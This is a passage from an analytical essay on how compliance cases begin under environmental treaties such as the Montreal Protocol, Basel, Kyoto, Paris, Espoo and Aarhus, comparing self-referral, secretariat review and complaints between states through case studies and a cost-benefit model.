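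A is close to zero under Basel, however generous the fund is, because a state with an overdue report can wait for the secretariat to refer it and still qualify for help. The first cases fit this explanation. Between the parties' meetings of 2008 and 2011, the committee received nine submissions from the secretariat and one from a state about itself. Waiting also saves a small environment ministry the work of preparing a submission. If the parties wanted more self-referrals, they could offer faster or larger payments to states that refer themselves. They might reasonably decide not to, because the fund exists to get reports submitted and it matters little who starts the case.

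### When there is not

Some accounts treat self-referral as a tool for states that lack capacity and can expect money. Russia, Bangladesh and probably Togo fit that description, but Israel does not.

In September 2025 Israel wrote to explain why it had used 4.33 weighted tonnes of HCFCs in 2024, against a limit of 1.60. HCFCs are refrigerants that largely replaced CFCs, and the Montreal Protocol is now phasing them out too. Israel had a working system of import controls but chose to relax it during the war. According to the Implementation Committee's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non‑Compliance Procedure* (2026), an emergency order in November 2023 lifted import limits for critical defence and medical uses, where older cooling systems still ran on HCFCs.

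Israel was not seeking aid either. A national programme is paying to replace the old cooling systems in government hospitals, and the defence sector plans to retire its own by the end of 2027. Consumption fell to 0.47 tonnes in 2025, well below the limit. In July 2026 the committee sent a draft decision on the case to the meeting of the parties.

The inequality can explain Israel's self-referral if the chance of escaping notice was close to zero, which it probably was. Every party must report its consumption each year, and the secretariat checks the figures against the limits. Israel would have had to explain the excess eventually, and by referring itself it could present the excess as temporary and war-related from the start. For the same reason, the case is weak evidence of how states handle breaches they could hide.

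It is harder to tell how much leniency Israel gained by reporting itself, because the Montreal committee is gentle with most states that cooperate, whoever starts the case. For example, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines exceeded its 2024 limit on hydrofluorocarbons by about 80 per cent, and there is no sign that it referred itself. The committee rejected its first plan to return to compliance, which would have taken until 2035, and then welcomed a revised one that runs to 2027.

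The parties treated North Korea much more harshly. It exceeded its HCFC commitments in 2021, 2023 and 2024 and went years without explaining why. In 2025 the parties suspended trade in HCFCs with it. The Montreal Protocol Implementation Committee records this as the first use of the protocol's most severe class of measures, so it evidently does not count the export limits placed on Russia in 1995. North Korea has since said that it cannot comply without foreign equipment and technology, which UN sanctions prevent it from receiving. The contrast with Saint Vincent suggests that the parties reward a credible plan and regular contact more than self-referral itself. If so, L is small for any state that intends to cooperate once asked.

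A single wartime case disproves the claim that states refer themselves *only* when they lack capacity and can expect money, but it can't show how often other motives are enough. Self-referrals by rich members of the UNECE air-pollution convention would be a better test, particularly if they concerned emissions that other governments couldn't easily check.

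## How do secretariats, expert reviewers and committees start cases?

Most compliance cases start when an official or expert checks a state's report against its obligations and finds a figure that is too high, or finds that the state has not reported at all. These cases don't require the state to refer itself or anyone else to accuse it.

The Montreal Protocol's secretariat and committee have worked this way for more than thirty years. The Ozone Secretariat's list of the committee's recommendations had reached entry 1,070 by late 2025. One case can produce a recommendation at every meeting, and some entries involve no breach, so this is not a count of cases. But only seven self-referrals are known, so nearly all of this work must have started some other way.

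### From a yearly report to a case

Each year, every party reports how much of each controlled chemical it produced, imported and exported. The figures are due by 30 September of the following year, though the secretariat encourages states to send them by the end of June. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports. The secretariat weights each chemical by the damage it does (to the ozone layer for CFCs and HCFCs, to the climate for HFCs) and compares the total with the state's limit. That limit is a percentage of the state's baseline, which depends on its consumption in certain earlier years.

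If the total is over the limit, the secretariat writes to the state and asks why. This letter settles many cases. In its July 2026 report, the Montreal Protocol Implementation Committee reviewed possible breaches by sixteen states, most of them in 2024. Six states had sent corrected figures that put them within their limits, and two more were within their limits after the parties revised those two states' baselines.

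One of the six, Zambia, corrected its figures only after the parties had formally declared it in breach in November 2025. It had reported HFC consumption 23 per cent over its limit. In March 2026 it explained that it had counted some refrigerant mixtures twice, once as mixtures and once as their ingredients, and the committee closed the case.

The committee can act even when a state doesn't reply to the secretariat, as it did with Cabo Verde. The country reported HFC consumption for 2024 equivalent to 108,546 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against a limit of 38,791. The secretariat asked for an explanation on 17 April 2026 and sent a reminder on 17 June. The three months allowed for a reply ended on 17 July, the day before the committee's meeting opened. The committee urged Cabo Verde to explain the figure and, if appropriate, to submit a plan with dated targets, preferably by 15 September, in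 time for the committee's next meeting. The parties could not have declared a breach before they met in November 2026, almost two years after the end of 2024.

A missing report is simpler, because there is nothing to calculate. The Montreal Protocol Implementation Committee's *ImpCom75 recommendations* (2025) treat four parties that had not sent their 2024 data by 31 October 2025 as in breach until the secretariat receives the data. A year earlier, the parties had made similar findings against eight states, including Iceland, which was also in the later group. By July 2026, all eleven states except Armenia had sent the missing data. The findings can't explain all ten submissions, because some of these states would no doubt have reported late anyway.

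Little of this routine is in the written rules. The Ozone Secretariat's *Primer for Members* (2024), a guide for new committee members, notes that the procedure has only sixteen paragraphs and that the committee relies heavily on custom and precedent. Under paragraph 3, the secretariat "may" ask a state about a possible breach, but in practice it seems to write to every state whose figures are over the limit.

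### The caseload in July 2026

Fifteen states had an unresolved problem with their data, limits or licensing systems when the committee met in July 2026. The Central African Republic appears twice in the table.

| Problem | States | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Annual or baseline data missing | Armenia, Azerbaijan, Central African Republic, Mauritania, Nepal, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saudi Arabia | The secretariat had not received the data |
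| Consumption or production over a limit | Cabo Verde, Israel, Mali, North Korea, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Tajikistan | The states' own figures; Israel also referred itself |
| No notice of a licensing system for HFC trade, with the deadline past | Central African Republic, Djibouti, San Marino | The secretariat had not received the notice |

The committee also followed up on an older plan by Kazakhstan, and its agenda included five requests to change baselines. None of the sixteen problems in the table required an inspection, a leak or a complaint from another government.

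Most of the over-limit cases concern HFCs, which many developing countries had to limit for the first time in 2024. Some of these cases are about poor records. Mali reported more than four times its permitted consumption, but it argues that its baseline is wrong because it could not afford a survey when it first collected the data. It has asked for a baseline 273.5 per cent higher. It supported the request with signed declarations from importers, but the committee also wanted customs papers, invoices or a survey report. Mali replied that it could not obtain such papers because of the security situation since 2012.

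The size of the excess varies widely. Tajikistan was about 8 per cent over its limit. In July 2025, the Montreal Protocol Implementation Committee set out North Korea's figures for 2021, which were 24.81 weighted tonnes of production against a commitment of 24.80, and 58.03 tonnes of consumption against a commitment of 58.00. An official free to choose cases would probably have ignored an excess of a hundredth of a tonne, but it became part of the case that led to the trade suspension of 2025.

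### Basel before and after 2008

The Basel Convention seems at first to offer a good test of whether wider triggers bring in more cases. Its committee had received no cases by 2008 and blamed this partly on narrow triggers. By 2011 it had received ten, nine of them from the secretariat. The parties also widened the secretariat's power to start cases.

But the parties widened the secretariat's power too late to explain the ten cases. According to the Basel Convention secretariat's history, the parties in 2008 told the committee to give priority to specific cases, as they had before, and to work out why none was arriving. The committee later considered all ten cases at a single session. The parties extended the secretariat's power beyond annual reports only after that, in 2011. The first nine referrals must therefore have relied on the original, narrower power, which the secretariat had held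 since 2002 without using it.

The prospect of money is harder to rule out as a reason for the referrals. The committee gained authority to recommend payments from the implementation fund for these states in 2011, which was also after the referrals. But it had been asking for that authority while the cases were coming in, and the secretariat may have expected funding to follow. A referral is easier to justify to a struggling environment ministry if it might lead to a grant.

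Encouragement from the parties is the explanation that best fits the dates. Before 2008, a secretariat official who referred a state would have been the first to do so, in a procedure that everyone described as non-confrontational. After 2008, the parties wanted to know why there were no cases. Ten cases under one treaty are too few to prove that this encouragement made the difference, and the secretariat may just have needed a few years to get used to the procedure. Still, the Basel committee's diagnosis in 2008 gave too much weight to the narrow trigger, because the existing power was enough to start nine cases once someone was willing to use it.

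The wider trigger had some effect later. By April 2024, the resolved secretariat referrals included cases that the old trigger did not cover, about states that had not designated a contact point or a competent authority. Money seems to have mattered most after a case started, because it paid for the work in the states' action plans.

The Basel Convention committee does more than handle individual cases. Its papers for 2026 include draft classifications of how well parties met their reporting duty for 2022 and 2023. A classification can put some pressure on a state even if no one opens a case against it.

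### Kyoto's expert reviewers

Governments nominated experts to a roster for the Kyoto Protocol's review teams, but the experts served in their individual capacities and did not review their own countries. The teams checked yearly greenhouse gas inventories and the national systems that produced them.

When the team found a problem, it first told the country, which had a set period to correct it or supply what was missing. If the problem remained, concerned a mandatory requirement and affected the country's commitments, the team had to list it in its final report as a "question of implementation". The secretariat then forwarded the report to the compliance committee. After a preliminary check, the committee's enforcement branch could suspend the country's right to trade emission units, among other measures.

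*The Desirability of Depoliticization* (Huggins 2015) lists the eight cases the enforcement branch had decided by early 2015: Greece, Canada, Croatia, Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine, Lithuania and Slovakia. All eight came from review reports. The only complaint between states, South Africa's in 2006, never got past the preliminary stage.

Most of the eight cases were about the national systems for estimating emissions. Canada's case was about its registry of emission units, and Croatia's was about the calculation of its emissions allowance. None was about a country that had emitted more than its target for 2008–2012, because the reviewers had to wait for the final figures for the whole period. Canada was on course to miss its target by a wide margin, and in 2011 it announced that it was leaving the protocol. Huggins notes that the decision was heavily criticized. A trigger that depends on final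 data is of little use against a state that expects to miss its target, because the state can withdraw before the data are ready.

The formal rule required the experts to refer unresolved problems, but they still had to decide whether a problem was resolved and whether the requirement was mandatory. The guidelines did not always make clear which requirements were mandatory. Huggins argues that the teams became informal diplomats, helping countries to fix problems before the final report. That was supposed to be the job of the committee's facilitative branch, which the teams largely bypassed. She doubts that small groups of technical experts would treat countries consistently, and would rather confine them to technical work. If they keep the wider role, she wants procedural safeguards.

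Her objection is strongest when countries with similar problems have different reviewers, since one might end up before the enforcement branch and the other not. But a country that corrects its inventory during the review has done what the procedure is meant to make it do, and sooner than a committee could have managed. The eight cases therefore understate what the reviewers achieved, though the number of cases alone doesn't show how many problems they settled well and how many they let pass.

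### Missing plans and reports under Paris

The Paris Agreement's committee can open a case without an expert's opinion when a state has not submitted a required plan or report, because the public record shows that it is missing. The committee's rules bar it from judging the content of those documents. It can therefore open a case on this ground when a state's ambitious climate plan is still in draft, but not when a state has submitted a very weak one.

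The trigger has produced many cases at once. States' new climate plans were due in February 2025, and 45 countries had still not submitted one when the committee met in July 2026, according to Changemakr's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026). If each missing plan counts as a case, the total is more than five times the number the Kyoto enforcement branch had decided by early 2015, and it excludes the other three failures on the Paris list.

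Twelve of the 45 countries had not answered the committee's repeated questions about why their plans were late. The committee decided to invite them to its September meeting to discuss the causes of the delay. Its members could not agree on whether to name the countries publicly, after being divided on this at the previous meeting too.

By 18 November 2026, 167 parties had submitted a plan, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from that month's climate conference. That left nearly thirty parties without one, down from 45. This fall is weak evidence that the committee's letters worked, because the conference was also an obvious occasion to publish a plan.

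Even a trigger based on missing documents can require some judgment, as it does for transparency reports. The first reports were due at the end of 2024, and UNFCCC's draft counts 140 submitted by mid-November 2026, so more than fifty parties had not submitted one. But the least developed countries and small island states may submit these reports at their own discretion, so the committee has to exclude these states before it knows how many of the missing reports are breaches.

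### Who takes responsibility for the accusation?

A government that complains about another has to defend its decision to do so. A secretariat that chooses which states to refer also has to defend its choice, and it must keep working with those states. Under an automatic trigger, no official makes that choice, because states agreed on the rule for referral before they knew which of them would be referred.

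Automatic cases are also less embarrassing for the accused state. If a country is one of 45 with an overdue plan, nobody has singled it out. This makes the procedure easier to accept but weakens the pressure to comply. The disagreement over publishing names suggests that blame becomes an issue again later, when someone has to decide how much to say about a state that doesn't respond.

Montreal's routine is almost automatic because the secretariat asks the same question of every state that is over its limit. As a result, a good deal of time goes to trivial or mistaken cases, such as Zambia's double counting. A secretariat with more freedom could concentrate on serious breaches, but it would have to explain why it had written to one state and not another, and a state that received a letter could suspect a political motive. For breaches that are easy to count, the uniform letter seems better,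 since the committee can still use its judgment later when it decides how far to pursue a case.

Uniform treatment also helps when committee members are in breach. In July 2026 Azerbaijan and Saudi Arabia had seats on the Montreal committee and both owed baseline data. Their representatives left the room, and the committee urged their governments and those of four other states in the same position to send the data.

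### When the accused pays the secretariat

The states that a secretariat may have to refer also pay its staff. The Montreal parties approved a 2026 budget of $5,912,612 for the secretariat's trust fund, of which they will contribute $5,412,612, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). Contributions follow the UN scale, which caps each state's share at 22 per cent, so a state at the cap would owe about $1.2 million, or a fifth of the budget.

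Suppose that Belmark pays that share and reports consumption over its limit. The secretariat writes to ask why, and Belmark's next contribution is late. The delay could put pressure on the secretariat without any threat from Belmark, though it might be unrelated to the letter. Late payment is common enough that the parties asked the secretariat's head to open talks with any state two or more years behind, so the same office contacts governments about both missing data and unpaid contributions.

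The routine gives the secretariat some protection against this kind of pressure. Its staff can truthfully tell Belmark that every state over its limit gets the same letter. Because the secretariat publishes countries' data, other governments could also notice if it left Belmark out. A secretariat that had to judge whether Belmark's conduct deserved an investigation would have neither defence.

It is hard to say how well this protection works for the largest contributors, because none of them is among the fifteen states in the table. They may be absent because they comply, since rich states have the staff to keep good records. The cases of Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan show only that the secretariat will raise missing paperwork with committee members. A case involving a large contributor well over its limit would be a much better test.

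General decisions about budgets and seats can also put pressure on a committee. A dispute over who should represent Eastern Europe on the Montreal committee delayed the end of the parties' 2025 meeting. Five of the committee's ten seats stayed open until an extraordinary meeting in July 2026, and the committee had to hold its own meeting after that. At the committee's meeting, the secretariat told members that the parties were looking for savings and would probably examine whether the committee's meeting arrangements were still appropriate. In November 2026 the parties agreed to try shortening another of the protocol's yearly meetings from five days to four. If the committee met less often, every case would wait longer, even though none of this was aimed at a particular case.

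### Breaches that do not show up in reports

Secretariats and committees mostly catch missing reports and cases where a country admits exceeding a limit, because they can detect these without visiting the country. Under most of these procedures, they cannot investigate inside a country unless it agrees. In July 2026, a secretariat official told the Montreal Protocol committee that, as far as he knew, the committee had never made a visit to investigate inside a country. Some committees can also act on letters from campaign groups, but under the Montreal Protocol, the Basel Convention and the Paris Agreement, they usually rely on what governments submit.

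The Montreal secretariat can use trade records as a partial check on what states report. For 2024, exporting states named the destination of 99 per cent of the exports they reported, and importing states named the source of 72 per cent of their imports. The secretariat passes the export data to the destination countries and offers the import data to the exporters. Governments can then compare the figures with their own and may find shipments they did not know about. Only 25 of the 71 exporting parties had asked for the import data by July 2026. The check also fails if neither side reports a shipment, and it can't detect chemicals that a factory makes and releases without trading them.

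HFC-23 is the clearest example of what the reports miss. Factories produce this gas mainly as an unwanted by-product of making a common refrigerant, and the protocol requires states to destroy it as far as practicable. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the protocol's scientific and technical panels told the parties in 2025 that emissions inferred from atmospheric measurements exceeded reported and estimated emissions by 9.6 to 13.3 kilotonnes. The protocol counts each tonne of HFC-23 as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the gap equals roughly 140 to 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Even the low estimate is some 2,000 times Cabo Verde's excess in 2024, which was about 70,000 tonnes on the same measure.

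The committee has a case on Cabo Verde but none on the HFC-23 gap, because nobody has established which countries the gas comes from. The secretariat can't send a query about a global total to any particular state. The panels also still don't understand what causes the gap, so part of it may not be a breach.

The parties could make such breaches easier to trace, but they have moved slowly. At their November 2026 meeting, they encouraged governments to share emissions data from atmospheric observations voluntarily and asked the scientific panel for more analysis, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They also discussed new monitoring stations in regions that have few, especially the Global South, but they could not agree on matters such as the operating arrangements for host countries and adopted no decision.

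## What happened when one state complained about another?

States have formally complained about each other to these committees only about a dozen times. In *State-to-State Procedures before Environmental Compliance Committees*, Bendel and Suedi count nine complaints under the Espoo Convention, two under the Aarhus Convention, one under the Kyoto Protocol and none under any other environmental treaty. The Montreal Protocol has allowed any party to complain since 1992, but by their count none did in more than thirty years. The Basel Convention's own figures, which run to April 2024, also show no such complaints.

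The twelve complaints come from ten disputes, because Romania complained to both Espoo and Aarhus about a canal, and Lithuania did the same about a nuclear power plant. Counting each state's Kyoto file separately would raise the total to 26.

In every complaint except the Kyoto one, a state objected to something its neighbour was building or planning. The Espoo complaints concerned nuclear plants, mines, oil and gas schemes, hydropower dams and changes to rivers. Complaints between states are rare in human rights law too. Bendel and Suedi note that no state brought a complaint against another to a UN human rights committee until 2018, when Qatar complained about Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Palestine complained about Israel.

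The Aarhus figure seems not to have changed since Bendel and Suedi published their count in February 2024. The July 2026 edition of Schneider and Andrusevych's case collection covers findings up to 2025 and includes only two cases that a state started. The collection is selective, but the committee had received only three submissions from parties by October 2024, and one of those was probably a self-referral.

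The Espoo figure may have risen. Espoo's committee has made findings about a barrier that Poland built on its border with Belarus, in the Białowieża Forest, a World Heritage Site. The EU and its member states backed Poland in statements from June 2026, published in the Council of the EU's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2026). They argued that Article 2(8) of the treaty, a clause on secrecy and national security, covers projects that protect the EU's external border.

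The EU statements don't identify who started the case. Belarus is an obvious candidate, because it has pursued the same grievance at UNESCO. In July 2026 it asked the World Heritage Committee to mediate with Poland over the forest, according to Reform.news' *Belarus Asks UNESCO to Mediate Dialogue With Poland*. If Belarus also went to the Espoo committee, the total is at least thirteen. The Espoo parties were due to meet in Geneva from 1 to 4 December 2026, with compliance on the agenda.

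### Romania against Ukraine: the Bystre canal

In the early 2000s Ukraine began work on a deep-water shipping route from the Danube to the Black Sea, through its part of the Danube Delta. It described the project as restoring an old waterway. Romania, which has the larger part of the delta, said it had learned of the work in 2002 and had asked Ukraine several times to notify and involve it.

Romania complained under Espoo on 26 May 2004 and under Aarhus twelve days later. Espoo required Ukraine to notify Romania, give it an environmental assessment and consult it. Aarhus required Ukraine to let the public participate in the decision, and Romania accused it of excluding local and international groups. The Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee (2004) recorded that Romania's formal claim cited only one provision, on what authorities must tell the public when they plan a project.

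The Aarhus committee issued findings against Ukraine in February 2005, about eight months after the complaint. The Espoo case took four years, partly because Romania asked in August 2004 for an inquiry commission, a panel of experts that decides whether a project is likely to cause significant harm across a border. Under Espoo's rules, the committee can't consider a complaint while an inquiry into the same matter is under way, so the request put Romania's own complaint on hold.

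The inquiry lasted until July 2006. The experts concluded unanimously that the canal was likely to have a significant harmful effect across the border. Romania then sent Ukraine five diplomatic notes in five months, asking to take part in the assessment. On 23 January 2007 it filed a second complaint, because Ukraine had still not supplied any assessment documents.

Ukraine had three months to answer. Four days before the deadline it sent the secretariat some papers, including an undated, unsigned notification, and the secretariat had to ask whether they were meant as the reply. At a committee hearing in June 2007, both states presented their cases, responded to each other and answered members' questions, according to UNECE's *Report of the Meeting of the Parties to the Convention* (2008). The complaining state therefore remained involved after filing, although Bendel and Suedi write that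 such states typically have no further part in the case.

The committee prepared its draft findings that autumn. Ukraine made its final decision to go ahead with the second phase of the canal on 28 December 2007, before the parties had considered those findings.

At their meeting in Bucharest in May 2008, the parties endorsed the committee's findings that Ukraine had breached Articles 2 to 6, which contain the treaty's main duties on assessment, notification and consultation. They issued a declaration of non-compliance and a formal caution that would take effect on 31 October 2008 unless Ukraine stopped the works, repealed its December decision and took steps to comply.

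Other parts of the decision were closer to the help states usually get from these committees. The treaty's budget would pay for an independent review of Ukraine's laws. Ukraine then had until the end of 2009 to write a compliance strategy that included a timetable and training. The parties also invited it to negotiate agreements with its neighbours, Romania in particular.

Romania was hosting the meeting and Romanian officials chaired it, which made the setting awkward. Ukraine objected that it had seen an addendum to the findings only just before the session. The secretariat replied that it had sent the document in English on 7 May and in Russian on 13 May. Romania's chairing probably mattered less than it might seem, because the meeting could not amend the committee's findings and could only decide what to do about them.

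A few weeks before the parties met, Ukraine set up a government council on the treaty. In a letter dated the day the meeting opened, its deputy prime minister wrote that Ukraine was ready to reconsider the canal decision, hold more consultations, accept an outside expert and host an on-site visit by the committee. Before the parties took their decision, Ukraine's delegation went further and told the meeting that Ukraine would repeal the decision on the second phase.

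These promises came four years after the first complaint, just as the parties were about to declare a breach. The timing suggests that the prospect of a public finding influenced Ukraine more than the diplomatic notes had, although the inquiry's unanimous opinion had also weakened its position. The Espoo Convention Implementation Committee's *Report of the Implementation Committee on its Fifteenth Session* (2008) shows that Ukraine's response was on the agenda of a session that ended on 30 October, the day before the caution was due to take effect.

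Changing Ukraine's law took much longer. The Aarhus parties adopted another decision on Ukraine's compliance in 2014, nine years after the committee's findings. Ukraine sent a progress report that December, and the complainant in a separate case brought by the public about the canal sent an update on draft legislation in 2015. The Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee (2017) was still reviewing Ukraine's progress in February 2017, more than twelve years after Romania complained.

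### Lithuania against Belarus: the Ostrovets nuclear plant

Belarus built its first nuclear power plant at Ostrovets, about 50 kilometres from the Lithuanian capital, Vilnius. *Hazardous installations outside the EU* (2026), a study of the Espoo proceedings, stresses how severe and widespread the effects of a nuclear accident could be and how much public concern the project caused. It also treats the plant as a matter of national interest, so the dispute was about more than procedure.

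Lithuania complained under Espoo in 2011, arguing that Belarus had not carried out the cross-border assessment properly. In February 2019 the Espoo parties concluded that Belarus had breached the treaty by failing to justify its choice of Ostrovets over other sites. By then the plant was nearly finished, and its first reactor began supplying electricity in November 2020.

The Espoo procedure continued after the plant had opened. Belarus and Lithuania each sent the Espoo Convention Implementation Committee a report for 2022–2023, and each commented on the other's. The committee then considered comments from both states and the EU and finished another draft decision on the plant. Lithuania therefore had a regular chance to contradict Belarus before the committee, years after it could have hoped to change the plant's site.

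Lithuania's second complaint, made under Aarhus in March 2015, accused Belarus of denying Lithuanian citizens detailed information about the plant while it was preparing the project and during construction. The committee found in 2021 that Belarus had "failed to comply" with several provisions. It recommended changes to Belarusian laws and administrative practice.

The wait was about six years, compared with eight months for Romania under the same treaty. In 2004 the Aarhus committee was new and had few cases. By 2015 the public alone had sent it more than 130 communications, going by the case numbers in Schneider and Andrusevych's collection. When a committee has many cases, states have to wait along with everyone else, and Belarus built most of the plant during this wait.

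Belarus left the Aarhus Convention in 2022. Lithuania's complaint was at most part of the reason, because the parties had also moved to suspend Belarus's rights in a separate case about its treatment of environmental activists. Belarus stayed in the Espoo Convention and kept sending reports, although the findings against it there were just as unwelcome.

Romania and Lithuania each won findings under two treaties, but neither case is good evidence that a complaint can stop a project a government badly wants. Romania came closer, since it complained while much of the work was still to come and Ukraine promised to repeal its decision on the second phase. Lithuania also complained well before Belarus finished the plant, but the Espoo parties took eight years to reach their conclusion about the site.

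### South Africa's complaint and the Kyoto deadlock

In 2006 South Africa complained about fifteen states at once, on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. This was the only one of the twelve complaints in which the complaining side had suffered no particular harm, and the only one that failed before a committee had examined it in full. Later accounts tend to misreport how it failed.

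The complaint concerned national reports that developed countries had to submit by 1 January 2006, including an account of their progress under the protocol. The Kyoto compliance committee already knew that some were late because its secretariat had briefed it in early March, as the rules required for any delay longer than six weeks. The committee asked for an update. It received South Africa's complaint on 26 May, according to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2006). The missing reports were then nearly five months overdue, not six as Bendel and Suedi state.

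On 31 May the secretariat sent the complaint to ten EU members (Germany, France, Italy, Poland, Austria, Portugal, Ireland, Luxembourg, Latvia and Slovenia) and to Canada, Russia, Ukraine, Bulgaria and Liechtenstein. The case went to the committee's facilitative branch, which had three weeks to decide whether to take it up.

The ten members of the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's facilitative branch could not agree. When they met on 20 June, three were absent, so the branch lacked the quorum to take decisions. It voted electronically the next day, at the end of the three weeks. A decision needed three-quarters of the votes. The results come from the committee's *Report to the Compliance Committee on the Deliberations in the Facilitative Branch* (2006), and the percentages exclude abstentions.

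| Proposed decision | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed with the complaint | 4 | 4 | 2 | 50% | Not adopted |
| Do not proceed with the complaint | 5 | 5 | 0 | 50% | Not adopted |
| Do not proceed against Latvia | 7 | 1 | 2 | 87.5% | Adopted |
| Do not proceed against Slovenia | 7 | 1 | 2 | 87.5% | Adopted |

Abstentions can't have counted as votes, because seven out of ten would have fallen short of three-quarters. This made no difference to the two main proposals, which each got exactly half.

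The branch neither accepted nor rejected the complaint. The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Report on the Meeting* (2006) states that "neither decision could be adopted". For thirteen of the fifteen states, the branch ran out of time before reaching a decision. It passed the matter to the full committee, which included it in its annual report to the parties.

Bendel and Suedi write instead that the branch dismissed the complaint on procedural grounds, but the grounds they cite come from a draft decision not to proceed, which failed with only five of the ten members voting for it. The draft listed three objections: South Africa was acting for a group and not just for itself, it had not named the accused states individually, and it had not supplied corroborating information or tied its claim to specific commitments.

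The difference matters to anyone citing the case as a precedent, because the branch never ruled that a state may not complain on behalf of a group or about several states together. Even the failed draft would have let any party raise the same matter again in its own name. Bendel and Suedi's criticism that the committee applied its rules too strictly is fair only for the five members who supported the draft, since the other five voted against it.

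The objection about evidence was also weak. Nobody needed South Africa to prove that the reports were missing, because the secretariat had been updating the committee on them since March. A member could still reasonably have argued that the rules put the burden of proof on the complaining state.

The accused states had little at stake, at least formally. If the first proposal had passed, the branch would have offered each of them advice and help, and it planned to finish by September. The case never went to the enforcement branch, which had stronger powers. Still, half of those who voted on the first proposal opposed going ahead. The published results don't show how each member voted.

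The branch dropped the cases against Latvia and Slovenia because both had sent their reports. Latvia's arrived on 25 May, a day before the committee received the complaint, so the complaint can't have prompted it. Slovenia's arrived on 12 June, twelve days after the secretariat had forwarded the complaint. The complaint may have led Slovenia to finish sooner, but a national climate report takes much longer than twelve days to write.

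### Montenegro, Albania and a milder procedure

Montenegro's dispute with Albania is the most useful Espoo case for comparing procedures, because Montenegro took the same problem to two committees and one of them handled it without any accusation. The dispute is about small hydropower plants on the Cijevna (Cem in Albanian), a river that rises in Albania and flows into Montenegro.

Montenegro complained under Espoo on 11 September 2019 that Albania had not considered how the plants might harm land and people in Montenegro. The following week, its government said publicly that Albania had not responded to its concerns and that Montenegro would use every international mechanism available (Total Montenegro News, *International Regulations to Protect Cijevna River*, 2019). In December, Albania told the Espoo committee that it had complied with the treaty. The committee had still not made a finding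 more than two years after the complaint.

Albania went ahead with construction. Its infrastructure ministry told Montenegro that it was building two plants, Dobrinja and Muras, and preparing for a third, according to Environment SEE's *Albania is building two hydro-power plants on the Cijevna River*. Montenegro did receive extensive documents from the ministry after requesting them under the Espoo Convention through diplomatic channels.

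In November 2019 Montenegro also wrote to the committee of the UNECE Water Convention, a 1992 treaty on rivers, lakes and groundwater that cross borders. The treaty was originally regional, but countries elsewhere can now join. Its nine-member committee can hear complaints between states and open cases itself. The committee also has an advisory procedure, which the parties created in 2012 and which "shall not be regarded as alleging non-compliance".

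Suppose Arland is worried about a dam that Belmark plans to build upstream. If Arland files a complaint, the committee has to consider whether Belmark has breached the treaty, and the parties could eventually issue a caution or suspend Belmark's rights. If Arland instead asks for advice, the committee considers how the two states should apply the treaty to their river. It invites Belmark to take part, gathers information from both states and gives them legal and technical advice.

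Under the advisory procedure, the committee can suggest changes to national law, help the two states negotiate an agreement, look for money or expertise, help them write an action plan and invite progress reports. It cannot recommend a declaration of non-compliance, a caution or a suspension of rights. A state can also ask for advice about its own difficulties. A country outside the treaty can take part if it agrees, which is useful on a river where only some of the neighbours have joined.

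The committee could still use what it learns during the advisory procedure to open a compliance case against Belmark later. A government with something to hide might therefore be cautious about what it hands over, even though nobody has accused it of anything.

Montenegro's letter led to the first use of the procedure. Montenegro did not make clear whether it wanted to complain or ask for advice. The committee chose to treat the letter as a request for advice, but kept open the option of starting a case itself. The Montreal committee had made a similar choice for Russia in 1995, when it treated a political appeal as a self-referral. On 31 January 2020, Albania agreed to take part.

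The committee held several sessions with the two countries and tried to get them to exchange information and set up joint monitoring of the river, its groundwater and its wildlife. Albania did not want a new body that would duplicate existing ones and proposed using a commission the two countries had set up under a 2018 agreement on shared waters. The committee suggested a joint technical group within that commission. The Espoo and Water Convention committees also agreed to share information on the case through their secretariats.

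The committee gave its advice in March 2021, sixteen months after Montenegro's letter. There was too little monitoring data for the committee to answer Montenegro's main question, whether the plants together would cause harm across the border. It advised the two states to monitor the river jointly and exchange data regularly. They began work on the technical group and sent a first progress report that May.

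This procedure compares well with the Espoo complaint as a way of getting two governments to work together. Albania took part, and the committee finished while the Espoo case was still open. But Albania may have been more willing to accept advice because it was already facing the Espoo complaint. It also had less to lose, because the committee could not use this procedure to tell it to stop building.

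Joint monitoring has been slow to develop. A UNECE agenda for a 2025 meeting of the Water Convention committee still listed follow-up to the 2021 advice. It also included a briefing on an Italian-funded project to improve groundwater monitoring in the river basin. The project would supply some of the data the committee lacked in 2021.

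## Why do states so rarely complain about each other?

States tend to complain when a breach hurts them far more than it hurts others and nobody else is already dealing with it. Breaches of environmental treaties seldom meet both conditions, because many of these treaties protect things that all states share and have a secretariat or committee that looks for breaches. States also fear looking hostile, but this probably matters less than negotiators suggest, since governments regularly bring trade complaints against allies and rivals.

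Researchers have proposed at least seven explanations, most of which appear in *State-to-State Procedures before Environmental Compliance Committees*. In that paper, Bendel and Suedi say the main reason is that complaints are seen as hostile, but they do not test this against the other explanations. The table shows what we would expect to see if each explanation were right.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
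|---|---|
| A complaint looks hostile | Complaints mostly between states already on bad terms |
| The accused state may retaliate in kind | States with breaches of their own hold back |
| Many states share the harm | Complaints about damage to one neighbour, few about global damage |
| Evidence is hard to get | Complaints where the breach is public or the complainant feels its effects |
| The complainant may have no part in the proceedings | More complaints where it can take part |
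| The outcome is weak | More complaints to bodies that can issue binding rulings |
| Other routes already do the work | Few complaints where secretariats, committees or bilateral talks handle the same breaches |

### When does a complaint pay?

All seven explanations fit into one inequality. A state complains when

p × b > c

Here p is the chance that the complaint succeeds, and b is the complaining state's share of the benefit from ending the breach. The state's losses from complaining, c, include damaged relations and the risk of retaliation as well as spending on lawyers and evidence. If the total benefit is B and the harm falls equally on n states, b is B divided by n.

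Suppose Belmark is breaking a treaty by releasing a gas that harms 190 other states equally, and ending the breach would be worth $190 million to them in total, or $1 million each. A complaint costs $5 million and has a 50 per cent chance of success, so its expected benefit to the state that makes it is $0.5 million. No state complains, although the expected benefit to all 190 together is $95 million.

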